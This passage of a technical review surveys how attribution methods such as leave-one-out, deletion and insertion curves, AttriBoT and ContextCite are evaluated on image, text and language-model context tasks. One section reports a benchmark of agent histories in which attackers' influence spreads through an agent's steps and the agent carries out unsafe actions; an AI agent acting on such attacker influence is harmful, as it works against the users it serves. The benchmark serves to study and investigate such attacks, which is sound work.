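*Back to the Baseline* applies more than 15 attribution methods to ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and scores them with eleven baselines. Some baselines fill the removed pixels with a single colour, such as black or the dataset's mean. Others use random noise, shuffle the pixels, or scramble the image's frequencies. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed so much between baselines that the paper calls the test unreliable for comparing methods. A researcher could pick a baseline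 that favours a particular method.

The insertion ranking was more stable on ResNet50, though less so on a vision transformer. The paper argues that this stability is misleading. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, which looks nothing like the training data, so the method that produces inputs resembling the training data soonest scores highest. About 80% of the insertion score came from inputs unlike the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from inputs that resembled it.

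These percentages don't show which inputs determine the ranking of the methods. The early steps contribute most of the area under a deletion curve because the curve is highest there, but every method's curve starts at the same point. If two curves are identical for the first 20 steps and then separate, the difference in their areas comes entirely from the later, less familiar inputs. Deletion comparisons may therefore depend on unfamiliar inputs more than the 80% figure suggests.

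*Back to the Baseline* tested twelve methods with ten baselines and found that the ranking still depended on the baseline when methods were scored by Δ, the difference between insertion and deletion. Blücher and colleagues had proposed Δ as a more stable score after testing six methods. *Back to the Baseline* suggests that they saw more stability because their baselines removed little information.

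Gevaert and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They scored 14 methods on 256 ImageNet images, replacing pixels with the dataset mean, a blurred version of the image, or random values. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores under each pair of rules.

| Test, most relevant pixels first | Mean and blur | Mean and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
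| Insertion | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Deletion is the more stable test here. This may be because both tests stop after removing or inserting 15% of the pixels, so deletion inputs are at most 15% filler, while insertion inputs are at least 85% filler.

But these correlations are computed across images for each method, then averaged over the methods. They measure whether a method does well on the same images under both rules, and they can be high even if the ranking of methods changes completely. Suppose method P has deletion areas of 0.2 and 0.4 on two images, and method Q has 0.3 and 0.5. Under another rule, P's areas rise to 0.4 and 0.6, and Q's stay the same. Each method's areas under the two rules correlate perfectly, but P is better under the first rule and Q is better under the second.

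### Why no baseline is neutral

A good removal rule should take away the feature's information and leave an input that the model can process normally. *Back to the Baseline* measures how much information is removed by how far the model's logits fall. It measures how normal the altered image is to the model by how close the network's internal representation of it is to that of the nearest training image. Among the standard baselines, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training images. Several baselines weren't neutral, since the classifier confidently assigned a class to an image that contained only filler.

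Filling the gap with realistic content has a different problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we remove the snow, a generative model will probably fill the gap with more snow. The output then hardly changes, so the snow gets a low score even though the prediction depends on it.

The paper's solution is to optimise an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero, which gives each model its own blank image. This baseline achieved a better balance than the standard ones, but scores that use it are less intuitive because "removed" means something different for each model.

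### Inputs unlike the training data

Many researchers object that when we remove features and the output falls, we can't tell whether the lost information or the unusual new input caused the drop. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak. They say the cause is clear for one trained model, because we replaced the features and the prediction changed.

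Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but training doesn't determine how a model responds to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Its response to such inputs may depend on the random starting weights or on technical settings.

One example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To score a word, we replace it with the mask symbol, which never appeared in that training. Suppose two copies of the model both give "good" an output of 0.95, but one gives the mask symbol 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The leave-one-out score of "good" is 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

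Hase and colleagues compared five removal rules by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measuring how much accuracy the model lost. They took a smaller loss as a sign that the inputs were less strange. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each, on SST-2 and on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two best rules were hiding tokens with the attention mask and replacing them with the mask symbol. Setting the embeddings to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol, and deleting tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask.

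The fifth rule averages the predictions over plausible replacement words. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best rule's, even though a sentence with plausible replacements should look more natural than one full of mask symbols. This casts some doubt on accuracy as a measure of strangeness, because replacement words can also lower accuracy by pointing to the wrong answer.

You et al. hid tokens, Zhou and Shah deleted words, and Achtibat et al. set embeddings to zero. Differences between their findings may therefore partly reflect how each model handles the altered inputs.

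### Training on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on altered inputs as well as the originals, so that the altered inputs used in the tests resemble its training data. They add a second copy of each training example, with the same label but with between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed at random. Test accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on inputs with tokens removed improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared.

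The new training also changed how the attribution methods compared. The table shows BERT results on SNLI, in percentage points of probability. The three search methods look directly for sets of tokens that score well, and all the results use the same removal rule.

| Method | Sufficiency, standard model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, new training | Comprehensiveness, standard model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, new training |
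|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| Gradient search | 17.55 | 33.98 | 53.15 | 49.36 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |

On the standard model, gradient search has better sufficiency than LIME and much better sufficiency than integrated gradients. With the new training, it does clearly worse than LIME and about as well as integrated gradients. Random search has negative sufficiency on the standard model, meaning the model is more confident with a few selected tokens than with the whole text. With the new training, keeping only the tokens that random search selects lowers confidence by 15 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make these scores easier to optimise, because a search can more easily find tokens that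 push the model's confidence to an extreme. This is a reason for caution about methods that search for the best curve.

But the new training produces a different model, so we can't attribute all of these changes to unfamiliar inputs. We also can't use this training to explain a model that is already deployed.

Gevaert and colleagues make a similar objection to an older test, ROAR, which retrains the model each time it removes more of the top-ranked pixels. The retrained model can learn to use other parts of the image, or even the shape of the masked area. ROAR therefore measures which pixels carry information in the data, not which ones the original model used. Hase and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem because it trains one model on random removals and then explains that same model.

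Unfamiliar inputs probably affect the curves more than they affect leave-one-out, which removes only one feature at a time. Some of the disagreement between the two could therefore come from erratic behaviour on those inputs rather than from stable interactions between features. Repeating the BERT comparison of AttnLRP and CP-LRP on a classifier trained with random masks could test this.

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image, instead of removing features, and measures how far accuracy falls. The plain gradient did best on this test, which is close to guaranteed because, for a small change of fixed size, the output changes fastest in the direction of the gradient. The test keeps the images realistic, but it measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of removing a feature.

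### Correlation tests on random sets

Two other common tests compare an attribution's scores with changes in the output, without removing features in ranked order. One of them, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of k features and computes the Pearson correlation between the sets' summed scores and the resulting falls in output. Ancona and colleagues used the same calculation for sensitivity-n.

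In an additive model, faithfulness correlation equals the LOO correlation for every set size k below n. Removing a set of features lowers the output by the sum of their leave-one-out scores, and faithfulness correlation compares this sum with the sum of their attributions. Over all sets of size k, the variances of the two sums and their covariance are all k(n − k)/(n − 1) times the values for single features, so this factor cancels in the correlation. An estimate from 100 random sets can still be off by about 0.1 by chance.

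Interactions can reverse the result. In the earlier redundant model, where either a or b is enough for an output of 1 and c adds 0.3, the leave-one-out scores are (0, 0, 0.3) and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

| Set removed | Fall in output | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| a and c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| b and c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

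For these pairs, the faithfulness correlation is −1 for leave-one-out and 1 for the Shapley values. For single features, the two values are swapped. A high faithfulness correlation on large sets is therefore not evidence that a method agrees with leave-one-out.

Infidelity measures squared error instead of correlation, so lower is better. If I is the list of amounts by which we lower each feature and a is the attribution, then, as Gevaert and colleagues define it,

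infidelity = average of [β(I·a) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²,

where f is the model, I·a is the sum of each change times its feature's score, and β is the scaling factor that fits best. Unlike Pearson correlation, infidelity penalises an attribution if we add a constant to all its scores.

The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, so the scores should be per unit of change, as gradients are. For the two investments, the plain gradient has an infidelity of zero. If we enter the leave-one-out scores unchanged and set each investment to zero in turn, the predicted fall for the second investment is about 100 even with the best β, while the real fall is 10,000. To compare leave-one-out fairly, we first have to divide each score by the amount its feature changed.

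### Whether the tests prefer the same methods

Gevaert and colleagues compared deletion, insertion, sensitivity-n, infidelity and several other tests on eight image datasets. Most pairs of different tests had fairly low Spearman correlations across images, and Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the tests may measure different properties.

Noise may explain some of this, because two noisy tests would correlate weakly even if they measured the same property. Sensitivity-n samples only 100 random sets of pixels, a tiny share of the possible sets in a large image. When Gevaert and colleagues repeated it 100 times on the same images, its results on large images were much less stable than those of a version that removes whole segments.

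They also used Krippendorff's α to check whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Most tests had fairly low values, and insertion was among the lowest on nearly every dataset. Even under a single test, the best method often changes from one image to the next. An average over many images can still be precise, but it is a weak guide to the best method for any one of them.

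*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest comparison, a benchmark called LATEC. It ranks 17 attribution methods on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe an object's surface), using three network architectures for each. On images, insertion, deletion and pixel flipping (another deletion test) correlated positively with faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, two tests that correlate attribution scores with changes in the model's output. These five tests correlated negatively with two others that were designed to fix their weaknesses. The results are evidence against a general split between tests based on curves and tests based on correlation.

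The published ranks are more mixed. On images, the insertion ranks have a Spearman correlation of about 0.5 with the faithfulness-estimate ranks, but below 0.3 with the faithfulness-correlation ranks. The second correlation rises above 0.6 without three attention-based methods, which rank 15th, 16th and 17th on faithfulness correlation but 7th, 4th and 3rd on insertion. These three methods work only on transformers, while the other methods' ranks also include results from two convolutional networks, so the architecture may explain part of the gap.

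We can make the same calculation for the 14 methods that LATEC ranks on point clouds.

| Pair of tests | Spearman correlation of the ranks |
|---|---|
| Pixel flipping and deletion | 0.75 |
| Insertion and deletion | 0.68 |
| Faithfulness estimate and deletion | 0.22 |
| Faithfulness estimate and insertion | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness estimate and faithfulness correlation | 0.13 |
| Faithfulness correlation and deletion | −0.48 |
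| Faithfulness correlation and insertion | −0.49 |

The curves rank the methods fairly similarly here, while faithfulness correlation tends to rank highly the methods that the curves rank low. The two correlation tests give rankings that have little in common, so they don't form a second group of similar tests. With only 14 methods, the small correlations in the table could easily be due to chance.

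LATEC changes the removal rule along with the test. On images, the correlation tests and pixel flipping fill removed pixels with black, insertion uses blurring, and other tests use random values or the mean. Some of the agreement and disagreement between tests may therefore come from the filler.

### Why occlusion's rank varies

Occlusion is the LATEC method closest to leave-one-out, and its rank on images depends heavily on the test.

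| Test | Occlusion's rank among 17 methods |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 3 |
| Region perturbation (deletes square patches) | 3 |
| IROF (deletes image segments) | 5 |
| Insertion | 12 |
| Deletion | 15 |
| Pixel flipping | 16 |

Occlusion does well on the correlation tests and on two deletion tests, region perturbation and IROF, but badly on the pixel-by-pixel curves. A general split between leave-one-out and deletion tests therefore doesn't explain its results. Klein and colleagues explain that occlusion scores whole regions, so it can't rank the pixels within a region precisely. It does better on tests that remove regions, which match the way it calculates its scores, than on tests that remove a few pixels at a time.

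Occlusion may also do well on region perturbation because, on ImageNet, that test removes only 10 of the image's 256 patches, and a deletion test that stops so early should resemble leave-one-out. Gevaert and colleagues describe no such limit for IROF, so the size of the features is the more likely explanation for occlusion's good rank there.

### Agreement about methods and agreement about features

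The studies in this section and the leave-one-out experiments calculate correlations over different things, so their numbers aren't comparable.

| The correlation runs over | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Does a method do well on the same images under both tests? | Gevaert and colleagues |
| Methods | Do both tests prefer the same methods? | Klein and colleagues |
| Features of one input | Do two attributions give high scores to the same features? | You and colleagues |

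Someone who wants a substitute for leave-one-out needs an answer to the third question, and a good answer to the second isn't enough. Two tests can both rank one method above another even when neither method is close to leave-one-out. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, Δ and the correlation with single removals ranked the other methods similarly, but the highest correlation among those methods, LIME's, was only 0.527.

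Two tests can also rank methods in opposite orders when the methods barely differ. If three methods produce almost identical attributions, their deletion areas might be 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302. A second test could reverse that order because of equally small differences, and the rank correlation between the tests would be −1 even though the methods agree about nearly every feature. LATEC compares ranks, not the sizes of the scores, so some of the disagreement it reports may come from such small differences.

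Klein and colleagues have published all 326,790 of their attribution maps, including those from occlusion. Anyone could use them to calculate how well each method's map correlates with occlusion's on each image, and check whether methods with similar curve scores also have similar maps. The maps contain only positive scores, so this would not test whether the methods agree about features that lower the output.

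## Approximating leave-one-out for passages in a language model's context

People often give a language model documents along with a question, then want to know which sentence or paragraph led to its response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this problem context attribution in *ContextCite*. In context attribution, the features are passages instead of single tokens or pixels. Several researchers working on it explicitly aim to approximate leave-one-out, so they can directly compare it with a method that needs less compute.

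Removing a passage here means deleting its text from the prompt. If R is the response, Q the question and C the full context, the score of passage i is

LOO(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i).

We keep the original response fixed and measure only how likely the model is to produce it. With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means that the response is about 20 times less likely without the passage.

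The score measures whether a passage influenced the response, not whether it supports it. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, a passage can state the same fact as the response and still have little influence, because the model had already learned that fact in training. A passage that the model misread can strongly influence the response without supporting it. They also describe the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we score only the second sentence, the passage with his birth date may score close to zero, because the first sentence of the response still gives the year when that passage is removed.

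Exact scores require a separate run for each passage, so long documents take a lot of computation. The Wikipedia articles in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. Each run also processes nearly the whole context, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of passages.

### Four ways to reduce the computation

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine four techniques. The first is exact apart from rounding, and the other three are approximations.

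- **Reusing cached activations.** In most language models, each token's internal keys and values, which the attention layers use, depend only on the tokens before it. Deleting a passage changes nothing before that passage, so we can store those keys and values once and recompute only what comes after. This halves the computation in theory. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times.
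- **Scoring paragraphs before sentences.** We first delete whole paragraphs, one at a time, and keep only the few with the highest scores. We then compute leave-one-out scores for the sentences in a shortened context made of those paragraphs.
- **Using a smaller proxy model.** The large model writes the response, and a smaller model from the same family computes the leave-one-out scores for it.
- **Pruning, then rescoring.** The proxy scores all the passages, we keep the highest-scoring ones, and the large model rescores those in a shortened context.

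The table shows what their formulas give for a context of 40 sentences in 10 equal paragraphs, close to the average for one of their datasets. The large model has 70 billion parameters and the proxy has 8 billion.

| Technique | Speed-up in very long contexts | Speed-up in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cached activations | 2 | 2 |
| Paragraphs first, keeping 2 of 10 | number of sentences per paragraph | 3.75 |
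| Proxy model | ratio of the model sizes | 8.75 |
| Pruning to 10 sentences, then rescoring | ratio of the model sizes | 5.8 |

The techniques can also be combined. The first three together would give a theoretical speed-up of about 500 times on this example, using a proxy with 1 billion parameters, 70 times fewer than the large model. Liu and colleagues report more than 300 times for their fastest combinations. At that speed, computing the attribution takes about a thirtieth as long as generating the response.

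The proxy method runs the full leave-one-out calculation on a different model, so its accuracy depends on how similarly the two models use the context. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the sentence scores from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with those from the 8-billion model and 0.88 with those from the 1-billion model. Proxies from a different model family did somewhat worse.

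### When a shortened context changes the scores

Scoring paragraphs first works well if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues compared the two across the paragraphs in HotpotQA and found a Pearson correlation of 0.97.

Deleting a paragraph removes every term, including interaction terms, that involves any of its sentences, and each term counts once. The sum of the sentences' leave-one-out scores counts a term once for each of the paragraph's sentences that it involves. The two totals therefore differ only if at least two sentences in the same paragraph interact. A correlation of 0.97 suggests that such interactions are small on HotpotQA or roughly proportional to the paragraph's score. But the correlation pools paragraphs from many questions, and a few paragraphs with very large scores could account for most of it.

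The technique can also fail without interactions. If one sentence in a paragraph scores 4 and another scores −4, the paragraph scores zero, and we would discard a sentence that matters a lot.

Another problem is that the sentence scores are computed in the shortened context, so they are leave-one-out scores for a different input. Suppose two paragraphs each contain the answer, so neither has a high leave-one-out score in the full context. If we keep one and discard the other, the only remaining sentence with the answer will get a high score in the shortened context. Pruning with a proxy can cause the same error.

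Liu and colleagues recommend deleting duplicate passages before computing any scores, because retrieval systems often return the same information more than once. This is sensible for finding the passage behind an answer, but the scores then describe the prompt without duplicates. Someone who wants to know about the original prompt still has to run it.

### Recovering the few large scores

To evaluate AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues computed exact leave-one-out scores for Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). They used about a thousand questions from each of the datasets HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers). Because only a few passages usually influence an answer, they tested whether an approximation finds those few.

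The generalised extreme Studentized deviate test, a statistical test for outliers, identifies the important passages. It takes the highest score, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If the result exceeds a critical value, the passage counts as an outlier, and the test removes it and repeats the calculation on the rest.

Suppose ten sentences have leave-one-out scores of 5, 1.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.2.

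| Highest remaining score | Test statistic | Critical value | Outlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.71 | 2.29 | yes |
| 1.5 | 2.47 | 2.22 | yes |
| 0.4 | 1.54 | 2.13 | no |

The approximation then has to rank the first two sentences above the other eight. Liu and colleagues measure this with average precision, which is higher when the relevant items come earlier in the ranking. They report the mean over all questions in a dataset.

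This test is reasonable for someone who wants to show a reader the passages behind an answer, but it leaves several parts of the leave-one-out scores untested. An approximation could swap the ranks of the two outliers, reverse the order of the other eight sentences or multiply every score by ten without penalty. The test also covers only high scores, so it doesn't check whether a method finds passages that made the response less likely. If an input has no outliers, average precision is undefined. The correlations for the proxies use every score, but large scores dominate a Pearson correlation, so these correlations add little evidence about the small scores.

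Some uses of the scores depend on these untested parts. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts AttriBoT's scores to label whether the model took each passage's information from the context or already knew it. Its rule sets negative scores to zero, divides each score by the total, and labels a passage as taken from the context if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. With scores of 10, 2, 1 and 1, only the first passage reaches the threshold of 1/4, although removing the second would make the response about seven times less likely. An approximation with perfect average precision could still space the scores differently and so change the labels.

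Liu and colleagues compared AttriBoT with four other methods: total attention to each passage, the size of the gradient for each passage, the similarity between each passage and the response according to a separate text model, and ContextCite. With Llama as the large model, none was both faster and more accurate than AttriBoT on any of the datasets. ContextCite needed orders of magnitude more computation to match AttriBoT's accuracy. But with Qwen on HotpotQA, attention's mean average precision was about 10 points higher than with Llama, so AttriBoT no longer had the best trade-off at attention's speed.

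The AttriBoT paper also compared the rankings with sentences that people had marked as important in HotpotQA. A version of AttriBoT that was 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out had only 10% lower mean average precision. The approximations agreed better with the human marks than with the large model's leave-one-out scores, so the 10% loss understates how far they are from those scores.

### ContextCite and random removals

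Like LIME, ContextCite removes random groups of features, in this case passages, and fits a linear model whose weights are the attribution. Each passage has a 50% chance of staying in each random subset, and all subsets count equally in the fit. The linear model predicts the logit of the original response's probability. The fitting method, LASSO, sets many small weights to zero, so ContextCite can work with as few as 32 subsets when only a few passages matter.

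Thirty-two runs are far fewer than the 166 that leave-one-out needs for an average article in TyDi QA, one of the datasets. The saving is small on HotpotQA, where the average is 42 sentences.

Liu and colleagues describe ContextCite as approximating leave-one-out scores, but the two methods measure different effects. With enough random subsets and no LASSO penalty, a passage's weight is the average change from adding it when a random half of the others are present. In terms of interactions, this is

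weight(i) = Σ m(T)/2^(|T| − 1), over all T containing i.

A leave-one-out score gives each of these terms a weight of 1. It agrees with the ContextCite score if the passages don't interact and both methods use the same output scale, but ContextCite gives large interactions much less weight.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attributions in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when we remove the k highest-scoring passages together, which is comprehensiveness for a set of size k. The linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution predicts the effects of random removals. For each random subset, we add up the scores of the passages that remain. We then compute the Spearman correlation, across subsets, between these sums and the response's actual probabilities.

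The redundant model described earlier shows how leave-one-out can do badly on both insertion and deletion tests. Its output is 1 if passage a or b (or both) is present, plus 0.3 if c is present. The table uses this output for every calculation and includes all eight subsets of the three passages.

| | Leave-one-out | Ideal ContextCite weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of a, b and c | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |
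| Drop when the top passage goes | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drop when the top two go | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Linear datamodeling score | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Leave-one-out is guaranteed to produce the largest possible drop when one passage is removed (k = 1), as in the first step of a deletion curve, but not when larger sets are removed or removals are random.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested k = 1, 3 and 5 on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. ContextCite with 32 random subsets consistently matched or beat leave-one-out on both measures. For k = 1, ContextCite could at best match leave-one-out, so its top passage must usually have been about as influential as leave-one-out's. These results don't show that the two methods give similar scores, since a method can beat leave-one-out on the linear datamodeling score only if its scores differ from leave-one-out's.

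AttriBoT does better than ContextCite in Liu and colleagues' results for a similar reason. Their test measures how well a method recovers leave-one-out's top passages, and AttriBoT computes leave-one-out scores, though often on another model or a shorter context. This is the definition-evaluation duality that Zhou and Shah described.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many passages contain the same information, and suggest testing it on a few random subsets not used to fit it. They also found lower linear datamodeling scores when the features were single words. One explanation they give is that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

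### An approximation with a guarantee

AttriBoT and ContextCite have no bound on their error for a particular leave-one-out score. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound that holds for all the scores at once if the model satisfies a condition called stability.

The algorithm gives each passage a number w between 0, fully present, and 1, fully removed. Intermediate values partly hide the passage from the attention layers. The change in output as one passage's w goes from 0 to 1 can then be written as a Taylor series, with a linear term, a quadratic term and so on. One backward pass gives the linear terms for every passage exactly. Using only these terms would resemble gradient times input, which fails when the output changes nonlinearly. The algorithm estimates the higher terms by measuring how the gradient changes along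 random directions that alter all the passages together. It computes leave-one-out directly for the passages whose estimates look least reliable.

Stability requires the coefficients of the series to shrink quickly at higher orders, with a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the context. Since the bound covers all the passages together, only a limited number of them can have a large effect. With a probability of 99%, every estimate then has an error of at most about ε after a number of runs proportional to

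√log(1/ε)/ε,

or after n runs if that is fewer. For an ε of 0.1 the expression is about 15, and for 0.01 it is about 215, but the unknown constant in front of it could make the real numbers much larger. Each run also costs more than an ordinary one because it computes higher derivatives. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm restricted to this kind of run can do better by more than a constant factor.

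Their experiment is a proof of concept on one prompt with 12 passages and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They computed the score of the passage containing the answer exactly and estimated the scores of the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured. This is consistent with stability but doesn't establish it for higher orders or longer prompts. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that with 12 passages, computing every score directly may be faster.

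### Leave-one-out on agent trajectories

A language model working as an agent takes many steps, such as reading messages, calling tools and saving notes, before the action someone wants to explain. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,351 histories of such steps. A language model helped label the step that was the root cause of each final action, and people reviewed the labels. The benchmark uses these labels as the standard and tests leave-one-out against them.

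The table shows how often leave-one-out and incremental attribution each ranked the labelled cause first. Incremental attribution reveals the history one step at a time and scores each step by how much it raises the log-probability of the action.

| Action to explain | Histories | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 37.2% | 62.1% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 54.1% | 34.1% |
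| Refusing an unsafe request | 409 | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| All | 1,349 | 53.7% | 36.9% |

Chen and colleagues write that ordinary task actions are consistently easier to attribute than the others. That holds for the incremental method, but leave-one-out did worst on these actions.

The 37.2% overstates how well leave-one-out did there, because it includes 117 of the 409 histories in which both methods were right every time. In those, the user's instruction came immediately before the action, and only a system message came before that. On the other 292, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in only 12.0% of cases, against 46.9% for the incremental method. But its average of 1/rank on these 292 was 0.512, which is possible only if it ranked the labelled cause second in about two thirds or more of the cases where it didn't rank it first.

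A likely explanation is that later steps repeat or build on the instruction. Once the agent has made a plan and called the right tools, the next action may be fairly predictable even without the original request. Deleting only the last tool result may change the action's probability more than deleting only the instruction, even though the instruction started the process.

Other results from the benchmark fit this explanation. For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues labelled the steps that spread an attacker's influence and the later steps that carried out the harmful behaviour. Averaged over the histories with these labels, leave-one-out's top three steps included 77% of the steps that carried out the behaviour, compared with 42% for the incremental method. They included 23% of the steps that spread the attacker's influence, compared with 37% for the incremental method. Someone investigating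 an attack could therefore have exact leave-one-out scores and still miss where the attack began.

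## How to choose a standard and test a claimed approximation

A good approximation of leave-one-out is useful only to someone who needs what leave-one-out measures, and the deletion and insertion curves suit other needs.

### The case for leave-one-out

A leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when we remove one feature and leave the others alone. Anyone who doubts a score can remove the feature and run the model again. The score depends only on the function the model computes, which is the main reason You and colleagues use leave-one-out as their reference.

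Leave-one-out also doesn't require ordering the features. It always uses the full input and the n inputs with one feature missing, so the attribution we're judging can't affect the inputs we test it on. Because the scores have sizes and signs, we can check those as well as the ranking.

Removing a feature and rerunning the model is an experiment on the model, so a positive leave-one-out score shows that the feature raised the output, given the removal rule and the other features present. It doesn't show that the feature causes the outcome in the world. If a credit model predicts more defaults when we lower the recorded income, that doesn't show that low incomes make people default. Sarpong and Commey warn that no standard attribution method shows that a feature caused a prediction, unless we add strong assumptions about how the data arose. This warning is right for claims about the world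 but too broad for claims about the model.

### Overdetermination

You et al. also describe leave-one-out as reflecting the "true contribution" of each feature, which is harder to defend when features are redundant. In Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", removing one adjective may barely change the predicted sentiment because the other two still convey it.

Suppose a model gives a seven-word sentence with three adjectives a 0.95 probability of being positive if at least one of the adjectives is present, and 0.50 if none are. Removing any one word doesn't change the output, so all seven words have a leave-one-out score of zero, even though the adjectives are the only reason for the prediction. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a word has no effect or that the remaining words are enough to produce the same output.

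The but-for test in law and philosophy has the same problem. It counts an event as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. If two fires reach a house together and each is enough to burn it down, removing just one would not save the house. The test therefore implies that neither fire was a cause, which seems wrong. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

One common fix counts an event as a cause if some set of conditions is enough for the outcome with the event but not without it. "Great" passes this test because "This movie is great" scores 0.95 and "This movie is" scores 0.50. The test requires the model's outputs for inputs with several words missing, which leave-one-out never uses.

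Overdetermination is a good reason not to read leave-one-out scores as a list of a prediction's causes, but the scores can still be used to predict the effect of one edit. If an editor asks what would happen if she deleted "great", the correct answer is that the prediction would not change.

### The case for the curves

Zhou and Shah argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency overcome this problem because they also use inputs with several words removed. We can check this on the film review. An attribution that ranks the three adjectives first has a deletion area of 0.67 and an insertion area of 0.89. The leave-one-out scores are all tied, and breaking the ties at random gives an average of 0.84 for both areas. Ranking the adjectives first therefore improves both areas, even though leave-one-out gives them the same score as "this" and "and".

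The curves depend only on the order of the features, which is a common objection to them. Zhou and Shah admit that the order they find by search doesn't show whether one word matters slightly or much more than another. They reply that nobody has properly studied whether the sizes of the attributions are useful beyond the ranking, that popular software often shows only the top few features, and that popular metrics rarely use the sizes. The last reason is weak because the dispute is about whether metrics should use the sizes. Someone who wants to know how far a probability will fall needs the sizes as well as the order.

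Another objection is that the attribution being tested determines which inputs the test changes. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studies models that estimate how much blood each heartbeat pumps out from ultrasound videos. It argues that insertion and deletion curves "presume the ranking is meaningful in order to evaluate it". Its own test instead removes a region that people have marked, so no attribution affects what is removed.

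The charge of circularity is overstated, since a meaningless ranking usually gets bad scores. But two methods are tested on different inputs. If the model behaves erratically on the inputs that one ranking produces, the areas under the curves will differ for a reason that has little to do with which features mattered. Leave-one-out and tests that remove random sets of features don't have this problem.

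### Matching the standard to the use

The film review has a different correct answer for each use.

| What someone wants to know | Answer for the film review | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if I delete this word? | Nothing, for every word | Leave-one-out |
| Which words are enough for the prediction? | Any one of the adjectives | Insertion area, sufficiency |
| Which words do I have to remove to undo it? | All three adjectives | Deletion area, comprehensiveness |

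Someone shortening a prompt wants a small set of passages that is enough to preserve the response. Someone removing confidential information wants to find every passage that reveals it. A single Δ is a poor guide for either task. For example, an order that starts with "great" and puts the other two adjectives last would work for shortening the prompt but not for removing the information, because it has the best possible insertion area (0.89) and the worst possible deletion area (also 0.89).

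If the aim is to find one set of features, searching for it directly may be better than ranking all the features. Møller and colleagues mention a metric called Minimal Deletion Set, which involves searching for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. For a context with several copies of the same fact, this would be closer to what the second person needs than the area under a whole curve.

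The choice of what to remove can reverse a conclusion. In the ultrasound study, removing the heart's ventricle from the two video frames that people had marked led to one conclusion about whether the model uses the ventricle, and removing it from the whole video led to the opposite conclusion. A plausible reason is that the first removal leaves the ventricle visible in the other frames, which would make this another case of overdetermination. According to the study, neither experiment is wrong, because they test different things.

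Chen and colleagues similarly describe leave-one-out and incremental attribution as complementary for agent histories. It makes sense to run both when an investigation needs to identify the origin of an attack and the step that carried it out.

### Testing a claim to approximate leave-one-out

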